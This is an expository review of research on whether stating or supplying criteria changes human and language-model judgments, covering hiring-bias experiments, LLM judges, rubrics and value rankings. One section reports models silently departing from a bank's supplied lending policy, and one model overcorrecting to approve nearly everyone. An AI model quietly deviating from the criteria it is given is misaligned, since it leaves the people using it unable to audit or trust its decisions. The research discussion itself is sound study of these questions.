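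The other self-written rules did less well. Setting ideal thresholds reduced bias in the first round only. Choosing a single qualification reduced bias in both rounds, but accuracy fell in the second. A fourth group set a minimum for every qualification, and this had no reliable effect on bias or accuracy.

The mildest intervention of this kind resembles a common form of criteria-first prompting. The 417 participants were asked which of the available information they should focus on to give an unbiased judgment, but were not asked for a rule. Their accuracy was 66.2 percent and their bias 0.09, practically the same as in the control group. Warning participants that they would later have to explain one of their decisions and the criteria behind it also had no detectable effect. People's judgments did sometimes change when they turned the information into a rule.

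A third round added the logo of a political party to each application. Without an intervention, participants were much more lenient towards their own party. This political bias was 0.36, compared with a bias of 0.08 for looks. Rules that people wrote from estimated averages roughly halved the political bias, to 0.17, but did not reliably change the bias for looks. The two-of-three rule reduced the political bias to about 0.07 and the bias for looks to about 0.01. In a fourth round, with 2,162 people who said they had hiring experience, both interventions again reduced the bias for looks, but only the supplied rule clearly improved accuracy.

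These comparisons do not isolate the effect of who wrote the criteria. Both successful supplied rules came with practice and feedback, and one also came with a warning about photos. The rule itself probably had the most effect, since feedback alone had a small effect and several interventions that only warned about bias had none. But the supplied rules were also better than the ones participants wrote. A fair comparison would give some participants a rule written by another participant. The contest also had no condition in which people chose criteria after judging. It shows that a rule can reduce the weight people give to an irrelevant cue, but it did not measure the weight of each qualification separately, so it does not show how the rule redistributed weight among the relevant cues.

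### Explaining a preference before choosing

The best-known evidence that stating reasons does harm comes from studies of preferences. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste strawberry jams. The ratings of students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert ratings than the other students' ratings did. In a second study, of 243 students considering which courses to take, analysing reasons again moved choices away from expert opinion, here the evaluations of students who had taken the courses.

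Some students in the second study rated every attribute of every course instead of analysing their reasons. Wilson and Schooler concluded that both exercises can harm judgment, because analysing reasons focuses people on poor criteria and rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. Analysing reasons would change the relative weights of the criteria, while rating attributes could leave the weights in proportion and shrink the differences between the options' values.

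Agreement with experts is a debatable standard, since nobody is wrong to like a jam that experts dislike. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore used people's later satisfaction as the standard. They showed 43 female students two art posters (a Monet and a Van Gogh) and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their choice of degree and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and privately chose one to take home.

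In the control group, 20 of 21 students chose an art poster, compared with 14 of 22 in the group that had analysed their reasons. The control group gave the art posters an average rating of 7.1 out of 9 and the humorous posters 3.9, while the reasons group gave them 6.0 and 5.5. About three and a half weeks later, the experimenters reached 40 of the students by phone. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters, on a combined measure that included whether they had hung the poster up and how much money they would want for it.

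### Do reasons shift the weights?

Wilson and colleagues attribute these results to a temporary shift in weights. People usually weigh the features of a picture in a way that suits them, without knowing how they do it. When asked for reasons, they think of features that are easy to put into words and sound plausible. Someone who loves a Monet may find it easiest to say that haystacks are a dull subject. She then gives that feature more weight than usual and overlooks whatever had attracted her, so she loses the tacit part of her policy. Wilson and colleagues predict that she will regret her choice when her usual weights return at home.

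Several details suggest that giving reasons, specifically, caused the change. Both groups wrote something, so writing in general can't explain the difference. The experimenter threw the reasons away in front of the participant before she rated anything, and nobody watched her choose, so she had little motive to be consistent or to impress anyone.

The ratings alone are more ambiguous. The gap between the two kinds of poster shrank from 3.2 points to 0.6, which would also happen if thinking about reasons only weakened people's preferences. But participants in the reasons group still had clear favourites, since those who chose a humorous poster had rated it 8.25 out of 9 on average, and those who chose an art poster had rated it 8.50. The averages for the two kinds converged because different people now preferred different posters, which fits new preferences better than weaker ones.

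The data on regret fit less well. If regret comes from choosing by temporary weights, it should be concentrated among people whose choice changed. The least satisfied participants were those who had analysed their reasons and taken a humorous poster, but the follow-up included only six of them. Participants who analysed their reasons and still chose an art poster were also less satisfied than control participants who chose one, even though most of the analysing group would probably have taken an art poster anyway. Some may have switched between the Monet and the Van Gogh, or looking for faults may have made them like their poster less, even if they would have chosen it anyway.

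None of these experiments directly measures how much weight people gave each criterion. With only five posters that differed in many ways, we can't tell how much colour or subject matter counted for anyone. A direct test would use policy capturing on a larger set of pictures, with and without asking people to analyse their reasons. Until then, a shift in weights is a plausible interpretation of the change in preferences, and the jam and poster studies had small samples.

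The explanation also predicts that stating a policy should not distort the judgment of people who can describe their own policy well. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing them, while knowledgeable people did not. The knowledgeable people gave reasons that were more consistent with each other and with their existing attitudes.

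### Telling people their own weights

If people describe their policies poorly, showing them their fitted weights might help. This is a form of cognitive feedback, which describes how cues relate to a person's judgments or to the true answers, whereas outcome feedback only reveals whether each answer was right. In 1989, William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor reviewed experiments on cognitive feedback. They found that telling people how the cues relate to the true answers improved their judgments, but found little evidence that telling them their own weights did.

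The lens model explains why. Consider again the recruiter whose fitted weights for test score, polish and career fit are 70, 20 and 10 but who states 45, 30 and 25. Whether she should move towards her statement depends on what predicts good work. If the three cues are uncorrelated, the matching index $G$ for two possible jobs is:

| Weights that predict performance | $G$ with her fitted weights | $G$ with her stated weights |
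|---|---|---|
| 40, 20, 40 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 75, 15, 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Following her own description more closely would improve her performance in the first job and worsen it in the second. She can learn which applies from information about the task, but not from a report of her own weights, because that report is the same in both jobs.

The contest results follow the same pattern. In the feedback intervention, people made 32 practice decisions, learned whether each was correct, and were reminded after mistakes to use all four qualifications equally. Roy and colleagues estimate that this raised sensitivity by 0.19 standard deviations across three rounds. The two-of-three rule, which specified how to turn qualifications into a decision, raised it by 1.35 standard deviations.

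Task information requires a true answer, or at least an authority on what should count. A person choosing a poster has neither, and an employer often has only the authority. In the employer's case, feedback about fitted weights can still show that a judge has departed from the chosen policy, but the employer has to decide whether that policy deserves to be followed.

### When criteria help and when they hurt

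The studies of applicants and of posters differ in what a list of criteria leaves out. In the contest, the screen showed all the relevant information as four scores, three of them numbers, and a rule mainly left out the applicant's face, which should not have counted. With the posters, people probably enjoyed much of what they found hard to name. In both settings, people's attention moved towards what they could state, which improved their judgment when the unstated cue was irrelevant and harmed it when the cue was valuable.

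A list also needs to be better than the judgment it replaces. People who wrote their own rules in the contest became fairer but not more accurate. Greater fairness is useful when nobody knows the right answer, but it does not protect against a bad rule. People who relied on a single qualification became less accurate. The large gains came from rules that were written by someone who knew the task and that participants could apply without interpretation.

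Fixing criteria early prevents a narrower class of errors, those in which a judge adapts the criteria to a favoured applicant or an unwelcome result. It does not help a recruiter who sincerely holds the wrong criteria, and it would not have helped the students with the posters, who gave their reasons before they chose.

A list of criteria for judging real job applications could leave out both the applicant's name and career fit. Both might then be given less weight, and a test that measures only the bias from the name would count this as a success.

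## Experiments in which a model is given criteria or weights

People judging applicants to an honour society became fairer and much more accurate when given a rule they could apply. Researchers can also give a rule to a language model. Because a model can judge thousands of cases, they can measure how much each cue counts with and without the rule, which the study with people did not do.

Such instructions differ in how much they specify. A prompt for the hiring model might list only test score and polish as things to consider, leaving their weights open. It might add that test score counts three times as much as polish. Or it might describe a whole policy, labeling every item in an application as a strong, moderate or weak sign of a good hire. A model could respond to one of these prompts and ignore another, so a finding about "rubrics" means little without knowing what the prompt contained.

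### Judges that favour style

Early evidence suggested that naming criteria does little. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with a fixed baseline model's. They rewrote the judge's instructions so that it gave a preference on each of five criteria (completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness) and an overall preference. The instructions did not say how much each criterion should count.

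Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges heavily reweight the criteria they receive. Averaged over four judges, the tested models' style scores correlated 0.999 with their overall scores, compared with 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

These figures are correlations between average scores, with one point for each model, and not weights. Models that write stylish answers may also write more complete and correct ones, in which case style would correlate with the overall score even if the judge gave it little weight. The judge may also have rated style to match an overall judgment it had already made. Safety could hardly correlate with anything, because most models had nearly the same safety score. Since every judge received the criteria, the experiment can't show whether the criteria changed anything.

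In a second, more informative experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered the best-scoring model's answers in one respect at a time and measured how much of its score it lost. Making the answers sarcastic lowered the score by 96 percent and compressing them lowered it by 63 percent, but changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13 percent. The alterations were not equally large, though, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error was in one place, where the judge (GPT-4o-mini) could have missed it.

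A correlation across models is also weak evidence about single verdicts. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a measure for those, which regresses a judge's overall verdicts on its own scores for each criterion, allowing for nonlinear effects and interactions, and takes the share of variance explained. In earlier results that the paper cites, this share ranged from 10 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 74 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The unexplained variance comes from both influences missing from the list of criteria and inconsistency in the judge. A high share would show only that the listed criteria account for the verdicts, whatever weights the judge gave them.

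*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) makes the comparison that Feuer and colleagues lacked, using the same family of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 judged the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts under the benchmark's usual criteria and under criteria that put factual and technical accuracy above everything else, including helpfulness. The outcome (a win for either model or a tie) differed on 26.9 percent of prompts.

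Rerunning the judge with unchanged instructions also changed many outcomes, 21.2 percent under the usual criteria and 19.3 percent under the new ones. The new criteria therefore changed only about 6.7 percentage points more outcomes than chance variation did, mostly where the judge's initial preference was weak, and they barely moved the overall score. Part of this small effect may have another cause, because the new instructions also stopped asking the judge to write its own answer first. Asking for a verdict without reasoning had a much larger effect, 28.2 points above chance variation, but this also meant dropping several instructions. Yorke counted changed outcomes and did not estimate weights, so the judge could have given accuracy more weight without changing many winners.

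### Seeing a difference and caring about it

A judge that lets a factual error pass may have missed it, or may have detected it and given it little weight. Cao and colleagues built their study around this distinction between perception and prioritisation. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 judges pick an overall winner for each pair. The judges also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour and level of detail, in both orders of presentation, which took another 182.7 million calls.

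Nineteen of the judges compared two answers about home workouts and split 8 to 11 over which was better. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent view on insight found the first more insightful. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on a question about stand mixers. All seven found one answer more concise and the other more vivid, but they split three to three over which was better, with one abstention.

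The judges' agreement on attributes is high on average but lower on some of the qualities that matter most. When judges picked different winners, their agreement was 64 percent on factual accuracy and 66 percent on the correctness of the final answer, compared with over 91 percent on harmfulness. But differences in how judges see the answers can't fully explain why they pick different winners. Cao and colleagues looked at cases in which two judges had clear views on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one, and the judges still chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time.

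The priorities also seem stable and specific to each judge. Weights fitted to two halves of a judge's verdicts matched closely (reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99), while the weights of different judges correlated only 0.61 on average. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

Because a judge's perception and its priorities can be separated, Cao and colleagues could change the priorities without changing the prompt. Their method, reweighting, keeps the judge's 87 comparisons and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce a dataset's own labels, which came from human raters, other models or a benchmark. The weighted sum of the comparisons then determines the winner, replacing the judge's own choice. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and all 21 judges improved.

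One dataset contributed much of this gain. Its preferred answers were plain and its rejected ones elaborately formatted, so a formula could do very well by penalising formatting, and agreement on it rose from 65 to 94 percent. The average gain over the other 16 datasets was 4.0 points. On JudgeBench, agreement fell from 73.2 to 70.9 percent, and from 93.5 to 80.5 percent for Kimi-K3, the best judge on that dataset. Kimi-K3's overall verdicts must have reflected something that a weighted sum of the 87 comparisons missed.

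Reweighting needs few examples. Cao and colleagues tested both reweighting and fine-tuning on four judges. Reweighting did better on all four when given 256 labelled pairs from each dataset, but fine-tuning did better on three of them when given the full training data.

### What a six-item rubric did to the weights

Cao and colleagues then compared reweighting with an ordinary rubric. For each judge and dataset, they took the six attributes with the largest weights in the regression on the labels and turned them into written criteria, without saying how much each should count. The judge read these and gave its verdicts. The researchers fitted weights on all 87 attributes to those verdicts and calculated their cosine with the target weights, meaning the ones that best reproduce the labels. For comparison, they also fitted a formula that used only the same six attributes. The alignment figures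 are cosines multiplied by 100, and the gains are percentage points of agreement with the labels:

| Judge | Alignment, no rubric | Alignment, rubric | Alignment, six-attribute formula | Gain, rubric | Gain, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.9 | 54.2 | 57.3 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.5 | 74.3 | 58.6 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.2 | 71.5 | 57.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 69.9 | 71.9 | 59.9 | 1.2 | 3.8 |

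Cao and colleagues conclude that rubrics give no direct control over the weights. This is literally true, because nobody could have worked out the resulting weights from the rubric. But three of the four judges moved toward the target, two of them by 14 and 20 points, which might be enough for someone who only wants to push a judge's priorities in a certain direction.

The exception, Qwen3.5-4B, is also weaker evidence against rubrics than its drop from 58.9 to 54.2 suggests. The six-attribute formula itself scores only 57 to 60, because it gives no weight to the other 81 attributes, which do have weight in the target. A judge that followed its rubric exactly and considered nothing else would probably score about the same, whatever its previous weights. Qwen3.5-4B may therefore have ignored the rubric, misapplied it or followed it too literally.

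Two of the judges reached 74 and 72, well above what six attributes can achieve by themselves, so they must have given suitable weights to attributes outside the rubric. Many of the 87 attributes overlap, and a judge told to look for correctness will probably reward logical validity too.

Cao and colleagues estimated the weights using attribute comparisons made without the rubric. If the rubric changed how a judge assessed the answers on those attributes, the comparisons would no longer be accurate. They did predict the verdicts of all four judges slightly less well once the rubric was in place, by 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The researchers did not repeat the comparisons with the rubric, so their results cannot separate changes in these assessments from changes in the weights. They also had no arm with irrelevant text, so some of the shift might have come from a longer prompt or more careful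 reading in general.

### A rule for conflicting sources

Zhang and colleagues included such an arm in an experiment on how models weigh sources that contradict each other. Their comparison of 13 models had already shown that models weigh sources very differently before being given a rule. Swapping the two sources' track records shifted Kimi-K2.6's choices by 88 percentage points but hardly affected GPT-5.4's, which shifted by 70 points depending on whether reports rested on independent evidence. Changing the order of the paragraphs shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points. Track records already decided GPT-6 Sol's choices, so a rule about weighing sources would add nothing new on that point, but following it would require a large change from many of the other models.

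For the experiment they chose three Qwen models, one with 9 billion parameters and two with 27 billion. Each model worked through 500 invented scenarios, for example about whether a binder was in the upper or the lower cabinet. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four. Just before the final question, the researchers inserted one of four texts or nothing at all:

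- irrelevant material of about the same length as the table-like record described below
- the relevant facts again, in a paragraph of prose
- the same facts, organised by source in a table-like record
- that record followed by a rule for weighing evidence.

The rule lists four considerations: each source's track record, the quality of the current evidence, whether several reports rest on independent evidence, and when the reported events took place. Under the rule, repeated reports of the same evidence do not corroborate one another, and the order of the text should not by itself decide the question. The rule has no numbers and does not rank the four considerations.

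Exchanging the two track records moved the models' choices by these percentage points:

| Text before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant material | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts organised | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Facts organised, plus rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule raised the effect of track records by 39.2 points in one of the larger models and 47.2 in the other. The irrelevant material, if anything, made the models slightly less sensitive to track records, so extra length is an unlikely explanation. (Zhang and colleagues did not add a second piece of padding as long as the rule itself, which would have settled the matter.)

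Restating the facts had a surprisingly large effect, given that the models had already read them. The two larger models could almost always identify the better source in a separate conversation, but they weren't using that information. Repeating it just before the question was enough to make them use it, even without saying that it should count. In criteria-first prompting, a model that writes "the first source has been right more often" in its list of criteria is also restating a fact. If its verdict then changes, the reminder may have caused the change, rather than the criterion.

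*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes a related effect in decisions under uncertainty. Adding a probability to the prompt, either the true one or the model's own estimate, substantially changed the weight that the models' decisions implicitly gave to different errors, although nobody had told the models anything about how to weigh errors.

The small model's result is harder to explain. Qwen3.5-9B identified the better source 86 percent of the time, but neither the facts nor the rule led it to use track records. Size may not be the reason, because models of equal size responded differently in a separate test on 300 scenarios. When Zhang and colleagues added the exact number of times each source had been right, the effect rose from 0.3 to 21.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.7 to 23.0 in Qwen3.6-27B, but stayed at zero in Qwen3.8-27B.

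### Side effects of the rule

Qwen3.5-9B did respond to other parts of the rule. The next table gives each cue's effect in percentage points, first with the organised facts alone and then with the rule added. "Independent evidence" compares two reports that rest on separate observations with two that rest on the same observation.

| Cue | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
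| Track record | 0.2 → 0.6 | 25.2 → 64.4 | 17.8 → 65.0 |
| Quality of evidence | 19.4 → 18.9 | 10.7 → 16.0 | 10.4 → 14.0 |
| Independent evidence | 36.2 → 58.2 | 54.2 → 73.4 | 25.4 → 44.8 |
| Time of the event | 44.7 → 35.5 | 82.3 → 70.5 | 90.2 → 90.8 |
| Order of the text | 26.5 → 26.1 | 2.1 → 1.7 | 2.2 → 1.4 |

The rule mentions the first four cues in similar terms, but their effects changed by very different amounts, and the time of the event lost influence in two of the models. In Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of track records rose by 39 points and the effect of time fell by 12. If the model had only become more consistent, we would expect both effects to grow, so its relative weights probably changed.

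Under the rule, models should discount the order of the text. By that stage, the larger models hardly responded to order any more, but the 9-billion-parameter model responded to it exactly as before. The rule also did not reliably remove the effect of repetition. Repeating the same messenger's report should have had no effect, but the effect grew from 12 to 17 points in Qwen3.5-27B and shrank from 9 to 2 in Qwen3.6-27B.

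The inserted texts also had effects that measuring only track records would have missed. Compared with no text, restating the facts made all three models less sensitive to whether evidence was independent, by 14 to 21 points, and more sensitive to when events had happened. In the smallest model, all four texts increased the effect of paragraph order, which rose from 17 to 35 points with the irrelevant material.

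The texts did not reduce accuracy when a trusted record settled the question. In those cases, every model gave the right answer every time in all five conditions.

### Describing an organisation's whole policy

Weller and Barkett gave models a description of a complete policy. They fitted weights to an organisation's past decisions, then described each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator according to the size of its weight. The model read this description before each case. In a separate feedback condition, they showed the model how its own fitted policy differed from the organisation's and told it to correct itself.

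The organisations were again the European Court of Human Rights and the German bank, whose 1,000 credit decisions came with 20 cues each. Five of the ten models that decided the court cases also decided the credit cases. These are the cosines between the organisation's weights and those of three models that did both:

| Model | Court, no guidance | Court, with policy | Bank, no guidance | Bank, with policy |
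|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | 0.70 | −0.25 | −0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.21 |

In the court cases, eight of the ten models moved toward the court's policy, but the gain was statistically reliable for only three, all of which had started some distance from that policy. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 gained 0.045 each. They already weighed the evidence much as the court did before they were given the description, so they had little room to improve. Their small gains therefore don't show that they would ignore a policy that differed from their own.

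The increase of 0.9 in GPT-5.4-nano's cosine is the largest in any of these studies, but the model probably learned more than how important each feature was. A negative cosine means that the model treated many features as pointing the wrong way, and calling a feature a strong indicator presumably also tells the model what it indicates. Learning the directions would raise the cosine considerably by itself, as it would for the stated weights of the fine-tuned GPT-4o. By the same calculation, a model that gave every feature equal weight and got 90 percent of the directions right would have a cosine of 0.69.

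The models did much worse on the credit decisions. All five moved toward the bank's policy, by between 0.01 and 0.24, but none ended above 0.21, and their accuracy stayed near chance. Fitted weights predicted each model's own decisions very well, so the models were following consistent policies rather than deciding at random, but those policies had little in common with the bank's.

### Cues the models would not adopt

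Weller and Barkett examined which parts of the bank's policy affected the models' weights. When models received the policy, the average relative weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, the weight on the loan's length from 0.06 to 0.18, and the weight on its size from 0.08 to 0.16.

The bank had also given some weight to personal status and sex (0.16) and to whether the applicant was a foreign worker (0.13), about as much as it gave to housing or length of employment. Models put less weight on both before reading the policy, and reading it did not bring their weights closer to the bank's. The average weight on personal status and sex went from 0.08 to 0.07. The weight on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models, including a drop from 0.15 to 0.03 in Claude Haiku 4.5, and stayed at 0.08 in the fifth.

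Some of this could be arithmetic, because the weights are relative. When a model starts to rely heavily on the checking account, the other weights shrink. But the bank's policy also puts weight on the checking account and still gives these two cues weights of 0.16 and 0.13, so the models did depart from what they had been told.

Weller and Barkett see two possible reasons for the models' resistance. Safety training may have taught them that sex and nationality should not decide who gets a loan, which would be a good reason to resist. Or they may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy, whatever its ethics. The results fit either explanation, because the cues that gained weight are ones anybody would expect a lender to consider. One way to find out would be to tell the models that some harmless but odd cue is a strong indicator. If they adopt it and still disregard sex, the resistance is about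 discrimination.

The first reading is partly reassuring for an employer, because a model may avoid copying the prejudices in past hiring decisions even when the prompt describes them as policy. But the model would also be departing from the supplied criteria with no indication that it had done so, and the next criterion it disregards could be a legitimate one.

Weller and Barkett also had the models label how important each cue was in each case. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 percent of cases. But the fitted weights show that the models relied on the protected attributes less than the bank did, and that they relied on foreign-worker status even less after reading the bank's policy. Someone auditing the labels would have inferred a bias that the model's decisions hardly show.

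### Feedback that went too far

In the court cases, the feedback condition moved six of the ten models in the right direction and helped Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly more than the plain description had. But Grok 4.1 Fast, which had been one of the three best-matched models, got worse, and its cosine with the court fell from 0.84 to about 0.50. Being told to correct itself apparently led it to change things that were fine.

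In the credit decisions, Grok first approved 37.5 percent of applicants. After feedback that this was low compared with the bank's 70 percent, it approved 99.5 percent. It had raised the constant in the weighted sum so far that the applicants' circumstances made almost no difference. Weller and Barkett could not compute a meaningful cosine for it, because a model that approves nearly everyone reveals almost nothing about its weights.

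Telling people about their own weights did little to improve their judgments, which gives some reason to expect similar trouble with models. The models were also told how their weights and approval rates compared with the organisation's, and Grok seems to have acted only on the approval rate. A model told about its error also can't check how large a correction it needs, because it decides each case without seeing its running total.

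### How much the instruction leaves open

The three 2026 studies gave models different kinds of guidance. The six-item rubric of Cao and colleagues only named criteria. Zhang and colleagues call their rule a weighting principle, but it too names its four main cues without saying how much each should count. In both studies the cues' weights often changed, by amounts that nobody could have predicted from the rubric or the rule. A judge given only a list of criteria evidently weights them according to its existing tendencies, as Feuer and colleagues suspected.

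Naming a weight is a stronger treatment than naming a criterion, but these experiments barely tested it. The rule in effect sets the weights of repetition and text order to zero, and the models followed it unevenly. Weller and Barkett supplied weights in words. One model might take "strong" to mean a third of the total weight and another two-thirds, and both readings would fit the instruction. Rubric items can be given numerical weights. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), for example, a model compares the criteria in pairs and a formula turns the comparisons into weights. But none of the three studies tested whether telling a judge that one cue counts three times as much as another, then reversing the ratio, would also reverse the revealed weights.

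A description of a whole policy may have produced the largest gains because it can correct errors that a short list can't, such as overlooking a cue or reading it in the wrong direction. It also passes on everything in the old decisions, including their prejudice. Because the model receives dozens of descriptions at once, it is hard to tell which of them had an effect. A researcher could find out by leaving out one cue's description at a time and refitting the weights.

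The model may also have made all these changes just because it was told to, since a supplied list is an instruction. An employer who supplies her own criteria may not mind why the weights changed, as long as they changed in the right direction. The reason matters when the list comes from the model, whether the model writes it before judging or is given its own earlier ranking in the prompt, because the list may then only repeat what the model was going to do anyway.

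## Experiments in which a model states its own criteria first

A list of criteria that the model wrote itself adds no outside information, so a change in its verdicts after writing one would be better evidence that stating criteria affects judgment than obedience to a supplied rule would be. What such an experiment can show depends on whether the model wrote its criteria before it saw the case, whether they were still in the conversation when it judged, and whether the researchers estimated how the model weighed the evidence or only counted correct verdicts.

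### A model's own ranking in its prompt

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. It covers 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity, which other researchers had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model compared the values in the abstract, two at a time, and also chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. An earlier team had developed the dilemmas from questions such as whether to lie to save a sick child.

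The abstract comparisons gave a stated ranking, based on how often each value won. For the revealed ranking, Mahajan and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system invented for chess players. It turns a difference in ratings into a probability along the same curve as the one for two job applicants, so a value's rating works much like a revealed weight. The researchers then reduced the ratings to ranks from 1 to 16 and measured the match with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. If $d$ is the difference between a value's two ranks, then for 16 values

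$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{680}$$

A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. Converting ratings to ranks discards information about how much more one value counts than another.

### What "depends" does to the match

When models had to pick a side in every abstract comparison and every dilemma, the match between their abstract answers and their dilemma choices varied widely between models. The match rose markedly when models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, for example, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

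Llama's conduct in the dilemmas had not improved, because only the stated ranking was new. An invented example shows how the option to abstain can change a ranking so much. Suppose a model has firm views on five of the 15 comparisons that involve truthfulness, and on five of the 15 that involve privacy. When it has to answer the others, it goes by something irrelevant, such as which value the question names first:

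| | Firm comparisons won | Other comparisons won | Score when forced to choose | Score when "depends" is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 5 of 5 | 2 of 10 | 47% | 100% |
| Privacy | 3 of 5 | 9 of 10 | 80% | 60% |

The model ranks privacy first when it is forced to choose, but it ranks truthfulness first in the views it holds firmly. If those firm views also guide its choices in the dilemmas, the ranking based on them will match those choices better than the ranking based on forced choices.

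Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect, and for many models the correlation fell to around zero or below. Both rankings excluded neutral answers, and some models gave few non-neutral ones. Two versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model, for instance, were neutral in nearly every dilemma. The few remaining choices aren't enough to rank 16 values, so a correlation near zero doesn't mean that these models act against their stated priorities.

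Even the most decisive model gave neutral answers to 48 percent of the abstract comparisons. A model will produce a complete list of weighted criteria if a prompt demands one, but much of the list may be as arbitrary as privacy's nine wins out of ten.

### When the ranking stays in view

For the main test, Mahajan and colleagues gave each model the dilemmas again, this time with its own ranking in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation. They used the rankings from the version that allowed neutral answers. The models had therefore stated their criteria before they saw any dilemma, and those criteria were in the prompt for every choice.

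If the conditioning account were right, the correlations should have risen. A few rose modestly, including those of Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but many fell, and the Claude models consistently did worse. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that a list of values in the prompt is often too weak to override a model's existing tendencies.

This is the best available evidence against the idea that models follow their stated priorities once they can see them, but it has limitations. If a model's ranking already correlated with its choices at 0.7, the correlation had less room to rise than to fall. The measure is also sensitive to where a few values are placed, since swapping two that are eight places apart lowers a perfect correlation by 0.19. And a ranking doesn't settle every case, because a model that puts truthfulness above privacy could reasonably tell a trivial lie to protect someone's medical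 records.

The experiment also had no arm with a shuffled ranking, another model's ranking or irrelevant text. A lower correlation could mean that the prompt moved the weights away from the list, or that it made the choices more erratic, which Mahajan and colleagues also consider possible. A shuffled ranking would help distinguish these explanations, because models that use the list would move toward the shuffled order.

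The length of the list may matter too. Mahajan and colleagues compare their result with *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, a 2025 paper by Andy Liu and colleagues that also steered models with system prompts. In that paper, alignment improved by about 23 percent with three values (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) but by only about 4 percent with six values modelled on OpenAI's published rules for its models. A ranking of three values covers three possible conflicts between pairs of values, a ranking of six covers 15, and a ranking of 16 covers 120, so it is plausible that models apply shorter lists more reliably. But the three results come from two studies that used different values and different measures of success, so they are weak evidence of a trend. An employer who wants a hiring model to follow its criteria still has some reason to ask for three criteria rather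 than 16.

### Answering a questionnaire first

Stating something about oneself can change later behaviour even if the statement is unrelated to that behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on four tasks. In a card game, the model was told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. In a test of deference, it answered a moral dilemma, was shown that someone else disagreed, and answered again. The other two tasks measured how models revise their confidence in factual answers and how strongly they associate social groups with stereotypes.

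The models also filled in questionnaires, either earlier in the same conversation or in a separate one. In one kind, the model rated how far it intended to follow a particular policy, such as playing the card game to avoid losses. The researchers chose the policy, so this is partly a test of supplied criteria. The other kind was a standard personality test with 44 items on the "Big Five" traits, such as openness and agreeableness. None of the items mentioned cards or disagreement. The researchers did not tell the models that a task would follow or that they should act in line with their answers.

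Averaged over the models, these were the results for the two tasks that changed most clearly:

| Questionnaire earlier in the conversation | Cards turned over | Answers changed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 55% |
| About a cautious policy (avoid losses, judge independently) | 8.1 | 0% |
| About the opposite policy (seek gains, defer when uncertain) | 18.9 | 43% |
| Personality test | 13.2 | 17% |

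Models moved toward whichever policy they had just rated, although nobody had asked them to adopt it. The deference column also shows that even models that had answered questions about deferring when uncertain deferred less often than models that had answered no questions. The policy in the questionnaire explains the difference between 0 and 43 percent, but something else about having a questionnaire in the conversation must have lowered both figures.

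The personality questionnaire makes this second effect clearer. It cut deference by 38 percentage points and increased the number of cards by almost half. In the confidence task, the average change in confidence rose from 0.16 to 0.29 on a common scale, though the researchers measured it slightly differently in the two settings. Only the stereotype test result hardly changed (0.91 without the questionnaire and 0.86 with it), probably because training fixes those associations more firmly.

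The models' answers on the personality test made no detectable difference to their behaviour. On the card, deference and confidence tasks, the strongest correlations between a relevant trait and a model's behaviour were only 0.06 to 0.07. A model's trait scores varied little from run to run, which could hide a weak link, but the correlations stayed near zero when assigning the models assorted personas made the scores more varied. Taking the test therefore changed the models' behaviour apparently regardless of how they answered, which is what the generic account predicts.

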